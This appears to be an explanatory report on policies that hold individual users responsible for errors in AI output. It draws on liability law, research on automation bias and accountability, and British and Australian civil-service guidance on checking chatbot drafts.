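# Making Individual Users Responsible for AI Output: How the Rule Works in Government, Law, Medicine, Policing and Software

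## What it means to make each user answerable for AI output

Under the user-responsibility rule, the person who uses, signs or sends an AI output must check it and answers for its errors. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a briefing on a new tax rule, reads the draft over and sends it to a client. One of the six sources it cites, a report with a plausible title and a real publisher, does not exist. Many employers, professional bodies and government departments would hold the employee responsible for the false source because the employee sent the briefing.

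The missing report is a hallucination, false content that an AI system presents as fact. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, builds text by predicting which words are likely to come next, so it can produce a citation to a document that does not exist. The false entry looks just like the five real ones, so somebody has to look the report up to discover the error. Checking here means comparing an output with an independent source well enough to find a material error. A sign-off is the formal act, such as a signature or an approval click, by which a named person adopts the output as their own, whether or not they have checked it.

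### Duty, discipline and liability

A policy that makes staff "responsible" for AI output can mean several things. It may impose a duty to check the output, for example by looking up the sources before sending a report. An employee can breach that duty without consequence if the sources are real. The policy may also expose the employee to discipline, from a warning to dismissal or the loss of a professional licence. Or it may concern liability, meaning who compensates a client who loses money by relying on a false report.

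The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, told them in *Good medical practice* (2013) that they were "personally accountable" for their practice and must always be ready to justify their decisions. It replaced those standards in 2024, and in its introduction to the new ones, *Get to know Good medical practice 2024*, it promises to consider individual circumstances whenever someone raises a concern. A doctor who falls short of the standards is therefore not automatically penalised.

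The employer usually pays the compensation. Vicarious liability is an employer's legal duty to pay for harm an employee causes in the course of work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The UK Supreme Court's *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023) sets two tests. The relationship must be employment or something like it, and the wrongful act must be so closely connected with the person's authorised work that a court can fairly treat it as part of that work. American courts ask whether the act fell within the scope of employment, and Geistfeld (2024, *New York University Law Review*) notes that they look at the type of work and the employee's motive. An employee who sends a client a briefing that it is their job to write should meet both the British and American tests. The British rule does not cover true independent contractors, so a freelance consultant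 who sent the same briefing would have no employer to pay for any harm it caused.

Vicarious liability adds an employer who can pay, but the employee remains liable. A New York appeals court refused to release a worker from a suit over a facial treatment merely because her employer might also be liable, as the New York Appellate Digest reports in *The Fact That the Employer May Be Vicariously Liable for an Employee's Negligence*. English law also lets the employer recover the money from the employee. In 1949 a lorry driver named Lister reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The father won £1,600 from the company, and its insurers then recovered the sum from the son.

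That judgment caused enough alarm that the British government appointed a committee, which published its findings as *Lister v. The Romford Ice and Cold Storage Company Limited* (Ministry of Labour and National Service, 1959). The committee found very few similar cases. In one, a crane driver in Sunderland had to repay £110 at £1 a month, which would take more than nine years. Employers mostly thought it wrong to charge a worker for ordinary carelessness, and when the negligence was serious they had usually dismissed the worker without seeking repayment. The evidence is old, but it suggests that, in practice, an employee who sends a false citation has much more reason to fear losing the job than having to pay the client.

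Professionals can also lose their licence to practise, which the state grants to a named person and an employer's payment cannot replace. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, killed a patient in 2017 by giving her a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, after overriding an automated medicine cabinet. The hospital fired Vaught and reached a settlement with the family, according to KFF Health News' *Nurse Convicted in Patient's Death Turns Fatal Drug Error Into a Cautionary Tale*. The state health department at first saw no reason to act on the complaint against her but later reopened it, according to the summary of the Tennessee Court of Appeals' *Radonda Vaught v. Tennessee Board of Nursing*. The nursing board revoked her licence in July 2021, and the appeals court upheld the decision, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tennessee court denies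 RaDonda Vaught's bid to reinstate nursing license*. A jury also convicted her of negligent homicide. The cabinet was ordinary automation, not AI, but a nurse or lawyer who accepts a wrong AI output is in the same legal position, because the regulator's decision is separate from any payment by the employer.

### Automation bias and the moral crumple zone

A competent employee may still send the briefing without looking anything up. Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong or to miss problems it fails to flag. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, report that many users, including some civil servants, trust AI outputs indiscriminately, and that systems that communicate in natural language influence human judgement more. The employee need not be lazy, since a tool that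 has been right forty times in a row gives its user a fairly good reason to check less carefully the next time.

When an automated system fails, a person who had little control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), names this arrangement after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, though a car's crumple zone protects the person rather than the machine.

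Her main aviation example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot raised the plane's nose when he should have lowered it. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators identified several causes, including poor training and the feedback the cockpit gave the crew, but American news outlets blamed the pilots in their headlines. Airbus already knew about the icing fault and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this aircraft.

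According to Elish, two features of the rules made that outcome likely. American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, however much of the flying the software does. And an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. Flight 447's autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way covered by its certification, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots. Similarly, if a chatbot comes with a notice that users must verify its answers and an employee sends out a false citation it produced, the product has still performed as its terms described.

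Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the lawsuits and press coverage focused on the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had almost no way of knowing about the fault, and that investigators had spent months looking for the cause before the public heard of it. Her argument is based on a handful of accidents and their news coverage, which is enough to show that the pattern of blaming operators exists, but not how common it is.

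### The case for the rule

The employee is the last person to see the briefing before the client does, and knows things the chatbot's vendor cannot know, such as which decision the client is about to make and which of the six sources that decision depends on. The employee is therefore better placed than anyone else to catch the error with little effort.

Schmitz and Bryson explain why an institution cannot accept the excuse that the machine did it. Accountability works on people because they have a lasting aversion to losing their rank, income or liberty. A developer can build software that responds to penalties, but can just as easily switch the response off or delete the memory of the penalty, so punishing a chatbot would achieve nothing. An institution that lets responsibility fall on its software creates what they call an ethics sink, where responsibility is lost. They hold that every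 decision involving AI needs a clear line of accountability to a human.

When the 1959 committee considered freeing employees from liability altogether, it raised a related objection, that industrial safety depends on workers still facing the consequences of their own carelessness. This argument assumes that people take more care when they are answerable, an assumption psychologists have tested in experiments.

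Schmitz and Bryson attach a demanding condition, though. Nobody can fairly take credit or blame for an output that no human could verify, at least within some stated range of certainty. The accountable person needs room for discretion as well as something to lose, and people in a moral crumple zone lack that discretion. The paper treats the condition as easy to meet in government because laws and decisions are both written in language that people can read. If an AI system highlights the disputed points in two documents, an official can open both and see whether it got them right. Checking is therefore possible in principle, including for the tax briefing, but the official also needs time to do it.

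### The case against it

The employee did not choose the chatbot or decide how many briefings were due by Friday. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) base their objection on such facts in *Unsafe at any AUC*, which applies research on industrial disasters to AI. They argue that designers and managers too often push hard decisions onto operators and users, and can then blame bad outcomes on misuse. In their example, a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not take, and the nurse, whose job has become supervising the chatbot, gets the blame for not catching it.

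They compare this with early factories, whose owners blamed injuries on careless workers. Engineers later designed machines so that workers had to perform the safety step before continuing. For the briefing, the equivalent might be software that blocks a document from being sent until each citation matches a real publication, whereas a policy reminding staff to check doesn't change the software.

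Deadlines make the problem worse. Kroll and colleagues describe "permanent rush cultures", in which organisations that fall behind schedule make up the time by cutting safety margins. The same could happen with AI. Suppose a briefing takes four hours to write by hand, while a chatbot drafts one in minutes and a proper check takes two hours. The chatbot then saves about two hours per briefing. A manager who sees only the drafting time may ask for four briefings in the same four hours, which leaves an hour for each. The employee will then sign all four with at least half the checking undone, whatever the policy requires.

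Another objection is that the rule can make a bad tool look acceptable. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) reports a 2022 argument by the scholar Ben Green that human oversight policies generally fail to fix the basic flaws in controversial government algorithms, while giving those algorithms legitimacy and shielding vendors and agencies from accountability. The objection is probably strongest where output is hardest to check. An official who reviews a single case may be unable to see an algorithm's flaws, but anyone with a library catalogue can find out that a report was invented.

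The two camps reach different conclusions, but both draw on Elish and want responsibility to follow real control. Schmitz and Bryson think a careful institution can design and buy the conditions for fair blame, while Kroll and colleagues expect institutions under commercial pressure to skip those conditions and still blame users.

### Four questions, and a test for scapegoating

Which camp is right about a particular workplace depends on facts about that workplace, and four questions bring most of them out.

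- What could the user control? This covers the choice of tool, the workload and the deadline, and also whether the user had the authority to hold a doubtful output back.
- Did anyone make checking possible? The user needs time, access to an independent source, and enough knowledge to recognise an error on finding it.
- Who took the blame? Dismissals and fines count, and so does the absence of any consequence for managers, vendors and the people who bought the system.
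- Did errors fall? A rule can distribute blame quite fairly and leave the number of false citations where it was. Only a count of errors before and after can answer this, and a list of punished employees is no substitute.

Critics of the user-responsibility rule often call it scapegoating. Here, the term applies only when the person blamed lacked the time, information or authority to prevent the error and those who had them face no consequence. An employee who had the time and library access to look up the sources but didn't is not a scapegoat, even if the employer was saving money on briefings.

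Vaught's case is harder, but she does not meet this definition of a scapegoat either. Fellow nurses testified that they could use overrides to get round delays while the hospital was upgrading its technology. The hospital did not at first report the error to regulators as required, and it told the medical examiner that the patient had died of natural causes. A lead investigator for the prosecution testified that the hospital shared some responsibility. These facts come from KFF Health News, which also reports that Vaught overlooked several warnings, including the words "Paralyzing Agent" on the cap of the bottle, so the information was available to her. The consequences fell very unevenly, and the makers of such drug cabinets have since changed them so that a user must type more than two letters of a drug's name, which suggests that better design could have made the error less likely, but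 neither fact meets the definition.

The Air France pilots don't fit the definition of a scapegoat either, since Elish grants that they should have had the knowledge and the time to recover. She still places them in a moral crumple zone, because she uses the term for the way a system channels blame towards the nearest operator, which can happen even to someone who made a bad mistake. The control room staff at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, come closer to being scapegoats. They had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the tank they relied on instead gave misleading readings, but newspapers blamed human error. Whether the staff meet the second half of the definition depends on what happened to the managers who had kept the reactor running for weeks with a pipe they knew was giving trouble.

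## When being answerable makes people check

The user-responsibility rule rests on an assumption the 1959 committee also made, that people take more care when they are answerable for their mistakes. Whether they do so with AI output depends partly on how much work a proper check takes and partly on how people behave once a machine has given them an answer. Simple arithmetic can show the first, and psychologists have studied the second in experiments since the 1990s.

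### What a self-interested user would do

Suppose a user cares only about their own gains and losses. They will check an output when

q × d × L > c

q is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that someone traces an uncaught error to the user, L is what the user then loses, and c is the burden that checking puts on the user. The left-hand side is the average loss from sending the output unchecked. Some users have a fairly clear idea of L, since American courts have fined lawyers whose filings cited invented cases. The formula assumes that a check finds every error and that the user can then fix the output or hold it back.

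The figures in this example are invented. A self-employed consultant asks a chatbot to draft a report with 30 citations. Looking up each one takes three minutes, so a full check takes 90 minutes. The consultant's time is worth $300 an hour, so c is $450. Each citation has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, so the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. If the client has a 20% chance of noticing, and the consultant would then lose $5,000 in fees and future work, the average loss from not checking is about $455, so checking roughly breaks even.

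Now suppose the vendor improves the chatbot, so that only 0.2% of citations are false. The chance of an error somewhere in the report falls to about 6%, and the average loss from not checking falls to $58. The consultant will stop checking unless L rises to about $38,600.

This can leave the client worse off. For a consultant who stands to lose $10,000, the average loss from not checking the old chatbot's work is $909, so the consultant checks and no false citation reaches a client. The new chatbot is ten times as accurate, which cuts the average loss to $117. The consultant therefore doesn't check, and about one report in 17 reaches a client with a false citation.

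The consultant weighs only their own loss, not the client's. If a false citation costs the client $20,000, an unchecked report from the better chatbot costs the client almost $1,200 on average, well above the $450 a check costs. Spot checks by the client would narrow the gap between the two losses by raising d. The table shows how large L has to be before checking pays when a few of these quantities change.

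| Situation (invented figures) | q | d | c | L at which checking starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 45% | 20% | $450 | $4,950 |
| Original chatbot, heavier workload | 45% | 20% | $750 | $8,250 |
| Better chatbot | 6% | 20% | $450 | $38,600 |
| Better chatbot, client makes spot checks | 6% | 60% | $450 | $12,900 |
| Better chatbot, automatic citation checker | 6% | 20% | $50 | $4,300 |

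In the row for a heavier workload, the consultant has taken on more clients, and the 90 minutes of checking now take time from work worth $500 an hour. In the last row, software looks up all 30 citations and leaves ten minutes of work for the consultant. A $5,000 loss is then enough to make checking worthwhile even with the better chatbot. But such software would detect an invented report more easily than a real one that doesn't support the claim, so it makes only some kinds of checking quicker.

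Rushed users have a further reason to skip checking. With the original chatbot, a consultant who has time to look up only 15 of the 30 citations spends $225 and reduces the average loss by about $193, because one of the other 15 may still be false. The full check just about paid for itself and the half check doesn't. (This assumes that the client reacts to one false citation as badly as to several.)

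If users have no authority to correct or withhold an output, checking it doesn't help them avoid the penalty, so no penalty is large enough to make checking worthwhile. In that case, a higher L only means a harsher penalty for somebody else's error.

### When the employer counts drafts

For a salaried employee, c is whatever they personally give up to do a check, such as an evening at home or a place near the top of the team's output figures, rather than $450. Their manager therefore has a lot of influence over c.

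Economists call this a problem of hidden action, in which an employer can't observe whether an employee does what the employer wants. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) discusses it in advice on managing American intelligence analysts, and cites the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Their 1991 work also showed that when two tasks compete for the same time, a stronger reward for the one that is easy to measure draws effort away from the other, even if the employer values both. An employer can count finished briefings, but can't tell from the signature at the bottom whether the employee checked a briefing for two hours or skimmed it for two minutes. If the employer pays a bonus of $50 per briefing, and a check takes as long as writing another briefing, an employee gives up $50 for each check.

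The employer can weaken the reward for output or find a way to measure the checking. But new measures bring their own problems. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of Heinz, a food company that paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. Managers shifted shipment dates and paid early for services they had not yet received, which produced steady growth on paper at a cost to the company. Similarly, an employer who counts ticked boxes marked "sources verified" should expect staff to tick many of them without necessarily checking the sources.

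Tetlock and Mellers also set out a basic model of pay that helps explain why institutions like to make individuals responsible. Results equal the worker's effort plus luck, and pay equals a fixed salary plus a bonus that depends on results. The more luck matters, the more a worker will prefer the fixed salary. The employer wants to reward skill rather than luck, but as luck matters more, passing responsibility for mistakes down the chain of command becomes more attractive. With AI output, hallucinations are part of the luck. A user can't prevent them and can only catch them by making the effort to check, so a rule that holds the user responsible for every one that gets through also moves that risk from the employer to the user.

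### Experiments with automated aids

People do not always calculate in this way. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka described how people behave with a computer aid when nobody holds them to account. She had 80 students fly simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. She told these students that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right.

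The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid made recommendations that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of the six on average.

Neither group had much to lose, so a difference in penalties can't explain the gap between them. The students also underrated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Checking took only a glance at a gauge, yet they still missed many of the aid's errors. The aid seems to have changed where they looked. It also raised their overall score from about 84 correct responses in 100 to 89, so an employer could reasonably keep it, but their remaining mistakes were concentrated where the aid was wrong.

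In work published in 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found less automation bias among participants made accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, reviews this research and reports that accountable participants missed fewer events and followed bad advice less often. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) repeats the finding and recommends that every AI system have a documented human owner who answers for its failures. This differs from the experiment because a system's owner may never see the output that goes wrong.

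A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with similar opportunities for error. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already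 have a licence and passengers to think about, so having to explain themselves to an experimenter probably adds little pressure.

The most discouraging result for the user-responsibility rule comes from a hiring experiment published in *Frontiers in Psychology* in 2023. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that 93 participants saw a dashboard with a suitability score for each applicant and could open more detailed screens to verify it. Telling participants about possible system errors led them to verify more, but telling them about their own responsibility did not. In the checking formula, a warning about errors raises the user's estimate of q, while a reminder of responsibility, which is all that many workplace policies offer, changes neither the chance of being caught nor the loss that follows. With 93 people divided among several groups, the experiment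 could easily have missed a modest effect.

### What extra effort and extra pay did

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. It also cites *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomised experiment with 2,784 people that directly tested the role of effort in checking. The researchers paid online workers £1.95 to review ten greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The workers saw each figure next to its source table, with a note saying the figure came from an AI, and had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors in some.

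Half of the workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures than the others and let more errors through, as the formula predicts when c goes up. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. Accuracy was about the same in both groups once Beck and colleagues controlled for workers' characteristics and time spent, so the extra effort changed the kind of mistakes people made much more than the number.

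The researchers also offered half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for ranking in the top 10% for accuracy, but the offer had no meaningful effect. This is a weak test of incentives, since a one-in-ten chance of 75p is worth 7.5p on average, about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suggest that the workers may already have been trying as hard as they could.

The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, although those rules were shown on every screen.

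That result weakens the assumption that a check finds every error. If a check finds only 31% of them, it lowers the chance that a false citation reaches the client only from 45% to 34%. For the consultant with the original chatbot, the potential loss would then have to be about $19,800, instead of $4,950, before checking pays.

Tetlock and Mellers make a related point about analysts who must judge from ambiguous evidence whether countries are building nuclear weapons. Pressure can make analysts better at telling which countries are building them only if it changes what information the analysts have or how they process it. Otherwise, it only changes which mistakes they make. An analyst who will be blamed for missing a weapons programme will raise more false alarms. Similarly, an employee who fears punishment for a false citation may delete every source that takes more than a minute to find,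 including some good ones.

However, suspicion of AI helped in the annotation experiment. About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI and automation a week earlier. The more sceptical ones rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall.

### Answering for the method or for the result

Under process accountability, people have to justify how they reached a decision, while under outcome accountability their employer rewards or punishes them only for how the decision turned out. A user-responsibility rule that takes effect only when somebody finds a false citation is a form of outcome accountability.

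Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research on accountability in 1999. They concluded, in Wilkins's summary, that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know the views of the person they will answer to. People who know those views can save effort by adopting them instead of anticipating objections. Tetlock and Mellers list studies in which accountability made people take contrary evidence more seriously, and others in which it made them defend earlier bad decisions or pay attention to irrelevant details.

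The user-responsibility rule meets the condition about timing, because users know about it before they send anything. It often fails the condition about the audience, because an employee usually knows that the manager wants a confident briefing. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability sometimes encouraged them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

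Psychologists have mostly preferred process accountability, in which people answer for their method. They worry that people who answer only for results become anxious and defensive. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, by Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, reviews this research and its blind spots. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out that most of the evidence comes from single laboratory sessions in which participants had little chance to learn. They instead ran a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand people and up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned forecasters to answer for their method, their accuracy, both or neither.

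Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who were not. Those held accountable for accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time. However, those held accountable for their method were better at sharing knowledge that improved other people's forecasts.

This is good evidence that outcome accountability can work but, unlike most users of AI, the forecasters regularly learned whether they were right. The consultant with the better chatbot who never checks will hear about a false citation roughly once in 86 reports, too rarely to learn much. A manager who asked after each report which sources the consultant had opened would give feedback every time.

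Process accountability can fail too. Tetlock and Mellers warn that it can become a bureaucratic ritual meant to deflect outsiders' questions. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* uses the phrase "procedural theater" for human oversight that exists in the workflow but is too superficial to protect anyone. A manager would quickly notice such superficial checking by opening two of the cited sources at random, but might miss it by reading only the consultant's account of the checking.

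### Who people blame when the cause is unclear

How much a user stands to lose depends partly on how other people divide the blame. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this with about 1,800 people. Participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was a human, in some cases the participant, and the other was either a human colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but did not establish which member had caused it. Participants then moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how much responsibility the first member should bear.

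People held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. Participants who read about an employee gave that person an average responsibility score of about 65 with an AI teammate and between 51 and 55 with a human one. Whether the team had falsified customers' finances or only misnumbered some files made no significant difference. Participants who imagined themselves on the team also took more responsibility when they worked with an AI, by 7 to 10 points across three experiments.

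Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as a constrained tool that follows its role, so they treated the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden it. In the experiment that measured perceived autonomy, it accounted for a little under half of the difference. The researchers found no support for two other possible explanations, that AI threatens workers' self-worth and that people see AI as lacking a mind.

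This looks like a moral crumple zone in how people assign blame, since participants knew nothing about whether the human could have prevented the mistake. But the evidence is limited, because participants were only imagining a bank, nobody lost a job, and the researchers did not register their predictions in advance. In three of the experiments the slider ran from one team member to the other, so participants could not blame the bank for choosing the system or the vendor for selling it. The effect was smallest when participants imagined themselves accused of discriminatory lending, and there those with an AI teammate gave themselves an average score of 48, still below the midpoint.

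Accepting responsibility also doesn't guarantee attention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research on drivers of self-driving cars. The drivers generally said they accepted responsibility while the system was on, but the more they trusted it, the less they kept track of the road. A user can likewise sincerely accept responsibility for an AI output and still not check it.

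### From the laboratory to the office

When Wilkins reviewed the field in 2019, he found only two published experiments on accountability and automation, both about monitoring a machine. The sessions were short, and a researcher was present as an authority figure, whereas few employees work under constant supervision. In his own experiment, 40 people played a simulation game without an authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures, so accountability may work without direct supervision, but nobody knew how long the effect would last. A workplace rule has to keep people checking for years, even after forty good briefings in a row.

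Laboratory studies may also exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. The four all tested experts on tasks similar to their own work. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake or expertise in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People with real responsibilities may well check more carefully than these participants.

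Most of these experiments, however, did not make people choose between checking and other uses of their time. Skitka's students could not go home earlier by ignoring the gauges, and no manager was pressing them to start the next flight. Each check took them a second, while the consultant's takes an hour and a half. Even if accountability makes people look at a gauge in an experiment, it may not make them spend an evening looking up citations.

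Workplace reports suggest that having to face an audience affects whether people check AI output. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), people in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria described verifying AI output when they expected someone to challenge it. A sales and marketing lead said that even when an answer seems right, they "have to go and do research to get the reference points" to defend it. These workers seem to respond to d and L much as a self-interested user would, though the evidence is self-reported.

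Surveys have the same weakness. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check AI output at least some of the time. That could include people who check only one answer in twenty, and the survey did not measure how many errors people missed. Kelley and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of office and professional workers, who described checking AI output against its sources or independent ones but said that a lack of time limited how critically they could think at work.

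## Guidance for civil servants in Britain and Australia

Guidance from the British and Australian governments makes staff responsible for the AI output they use. Both governments are also pressing staff to use AI more. An official who drafts a briefing with a chatbot therefore has to check it but also has a reason to work quickly, and often the same department requires the checking and encourages the speed.

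### Which British texts apply

Britain's first guidance, *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI*, appeared in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release. Officials could use public chatbots to read up on an unfamiliar topic or summarise a published article, provided they entered nothing sensitive. They had to verify every fact against another reliable source and cite the chatbot in a footnote, and the government reminded them that users are "responsible for their own actions". The guidance said a summary could save time on a briefing but did not estimate how long verification might take.

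A longer framework replaced that guidance in January 2024, and the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* replaced the framework in February 2025. The Playbook tells end-users, such as officials using an AI system, to take responsibility for the system's outputs and their consequences (UK Government, 2025). They should check that outputs are accurate and lawful and don't harm or discriminate against anyone. Two paragraphs later, the Playbook adds that responsibility for any output or decision "always rests with the public organisation".

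The two statements are consistent if the official has a duty to check and the department answers to the public for whatever it issues. But neither sets out what should happen inside the department when an official misses a false citation. A manager could quote the first statement to discipline the official, who could quote the second in reply. The government also wants each AI project to have a senior responsible owner and departments to define who is responsible at every stage from the developer to the end-user, so the official should at least not be the only person named as responsible.

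It is unclear whether the Playbook still applies. In March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, wrote that the AI Knowledge Hub, a website that opened in May 2025, "supersedes" it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces her answer. But the AI Knowledge Hub's *How-tos and resources* describes the site's material as complementing and updating the Playbook, and labels several pages as drafts taken from it. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* also lists an update to the Playbook's section on buying AI for April 2026, which suggests that the government had not replaced the Playbook.

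The Playbook probably remains in use while the AI Knowledge Hub gradually takes it over. This makes little difference to an official sending a briefing, because the Hub keeps the Playbook's ten principles, the first of which requires users to verify outputs because they are not always accurate. Neither text includes the reassuring sentence about the organisation's responsibility in its ten principles, so an official who reads only that list will learn of the duty to verify but not of the organisation's responsibility.

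None of these texts is a law, and the Hub states that it is neither legal guidance nor a comprehensive source of AI policy. Individual officials are bound by their terms of employment, which include the Civil Service Code, and by departmental rules, which the Playbook tells staff to follow. Some of those rules are strict. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, updated in April 2026, uses the word "must" to mark a requirement.

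Under *Ethics*, the guidance from the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs, staff remain responsible for all AI outputs, review each one before using it, and don't rely on AI for an important decision whose reasons they can't explain. Before using a tool, they ask themselves five questions, including whether they accept responsibility for its outputs. Anyone who can't answer yes to all five has to change their approach. An official can therefore decline the responsibility by not using the tool, but only if the deadline leaves time to do the work by hand.

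### What Australia tells its staff

The Australian Government's *Using public generative AI tools safely and responsibly* covers employees, contractors and consultants who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Users must check outputs for accuracy, fairness and bias, undertake training, and stay accountable for anything they create, share or use. They may enter ordinary official information, but not personal information or anything classified as sensitive or above. They must not let AI make final decisions on advice or services. An agency's own policy takes precedence over this guidance.

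Neither this guidance nor the first British one names a penalty, although South Africa has suspended officials over AI errors. Patrick Gorman, Australia's assistant minister for the public service, was blunter at an online summit in March 2026. *'AI wrote it' is today's version of 'the dog ate my homework'* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him telling staff, "You are personally accountable for your use of generative AI." He said this covered AI errors and any work below their department's usual standard. He also told them that AI was "no longer optional" and that every value of the Australian Public Service (APS) applies to every use of it.

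Those values, which include accountability, are in the Public Service Act, and an employee who breaches the accompanying code of conduct can lose their job. The duty Gorman described already has some legal force, although his speech created no new rule.

In *Introducing the APS AI Plan*, the Australian Department of Finance also promises every public servant training, access to AI tools, and support from Chief AI Officers, whose stated purpose is to promote adoption. The Australian Government's *Appendix A* requires agencies to make training on responsible use compulsory and to name owners for their AI systems. AAP's *Purpose-built public servant chatbot in federal AI push* describes GovAI Chat, a chatbot for every public servant's laptop, as part of a drive for more AI use and higher productivity.

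The Department of Finance's staff rules, dated March and April 2026, are more specific. Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance* reports that staff must complete a course before using AI and must register some sensitive uses. They must also disclose their use of AI in several situations, including when no subject expert has reviewed the content. In that case, readers know that the content hasn't been reviewed, but they have to check it themselves.

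### What officials get in return

A duty to check is easier to meet with some help from the employer. The table compares what the two governments offer.

| What would help an official check | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | Assist, a chatbot cleared for use across government | GovAI Chat, planned for every public servant |
| Training | Free online courses and up to five days' learning a year | Compulsory training on responsible use |
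| Time to check a particular output | Not part of the learning allowance | No mention in the staff guidance |
| A second reader | Two levels of oversight for press releases and similar material | Disclosure at the Department of Finance when no expert has reviewed the content |
| A way to refuse | Freedom to conclude that AI is the wrong tool, and a route for reporting problems | Final decisions stay with people, but everyone must learn to use AI |

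Both governments are fairly generous with tools and training. Training matters because an official who has never seen a hallucination may not think to look for one. But the five days a year are for learning, so they don't give officials time to check the sources in a briefing.

Guidance less often requires a second person to check AI output. Government Communications, the British civil service's communications arm, requires both the person who creates a press release, poster or mailing and the person who leads the activity to oversee any use of generative AI in it. For other work, the Playbook calls for human validation when the impact or risk is high. One of the UK Government's *AI Playbook Posters* asks for a "trained and qualified person" to review outputs, but that person could easily be the official who wrote the prompt.

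The two countries differ most on whether officials can refuse to use AI. British officials can point to the Playbook's advice that AI is sometimes not the best solution. Gorman told Australian officials that they must learn the tools, which need not mean using them for every task. Still, a junior official would need some confidence to insist on writing a briefing without AI when their minister has called it no longer optional and their agency has a senior officer to promote it.

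### Time saved and time spent checking

The same governments promote these tools as a way to get more done. At the Playbook's launch, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, urged public sector technologists to use AI "at whiplash speed", according to Global Government Forum's *UK government issues AI playbook to repair ‘broken public services’*. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, promises in the foreword that AI will help government deliver more with less.

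In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, for a three-month trial. The officials estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, which is the best-known British figure for time saved. Some may have subtracted the time they spent checking its output and others may not, and the average doesn't show how many did. If none of them did, looking up nine citations a day at three minutes each would use up the whole saving.

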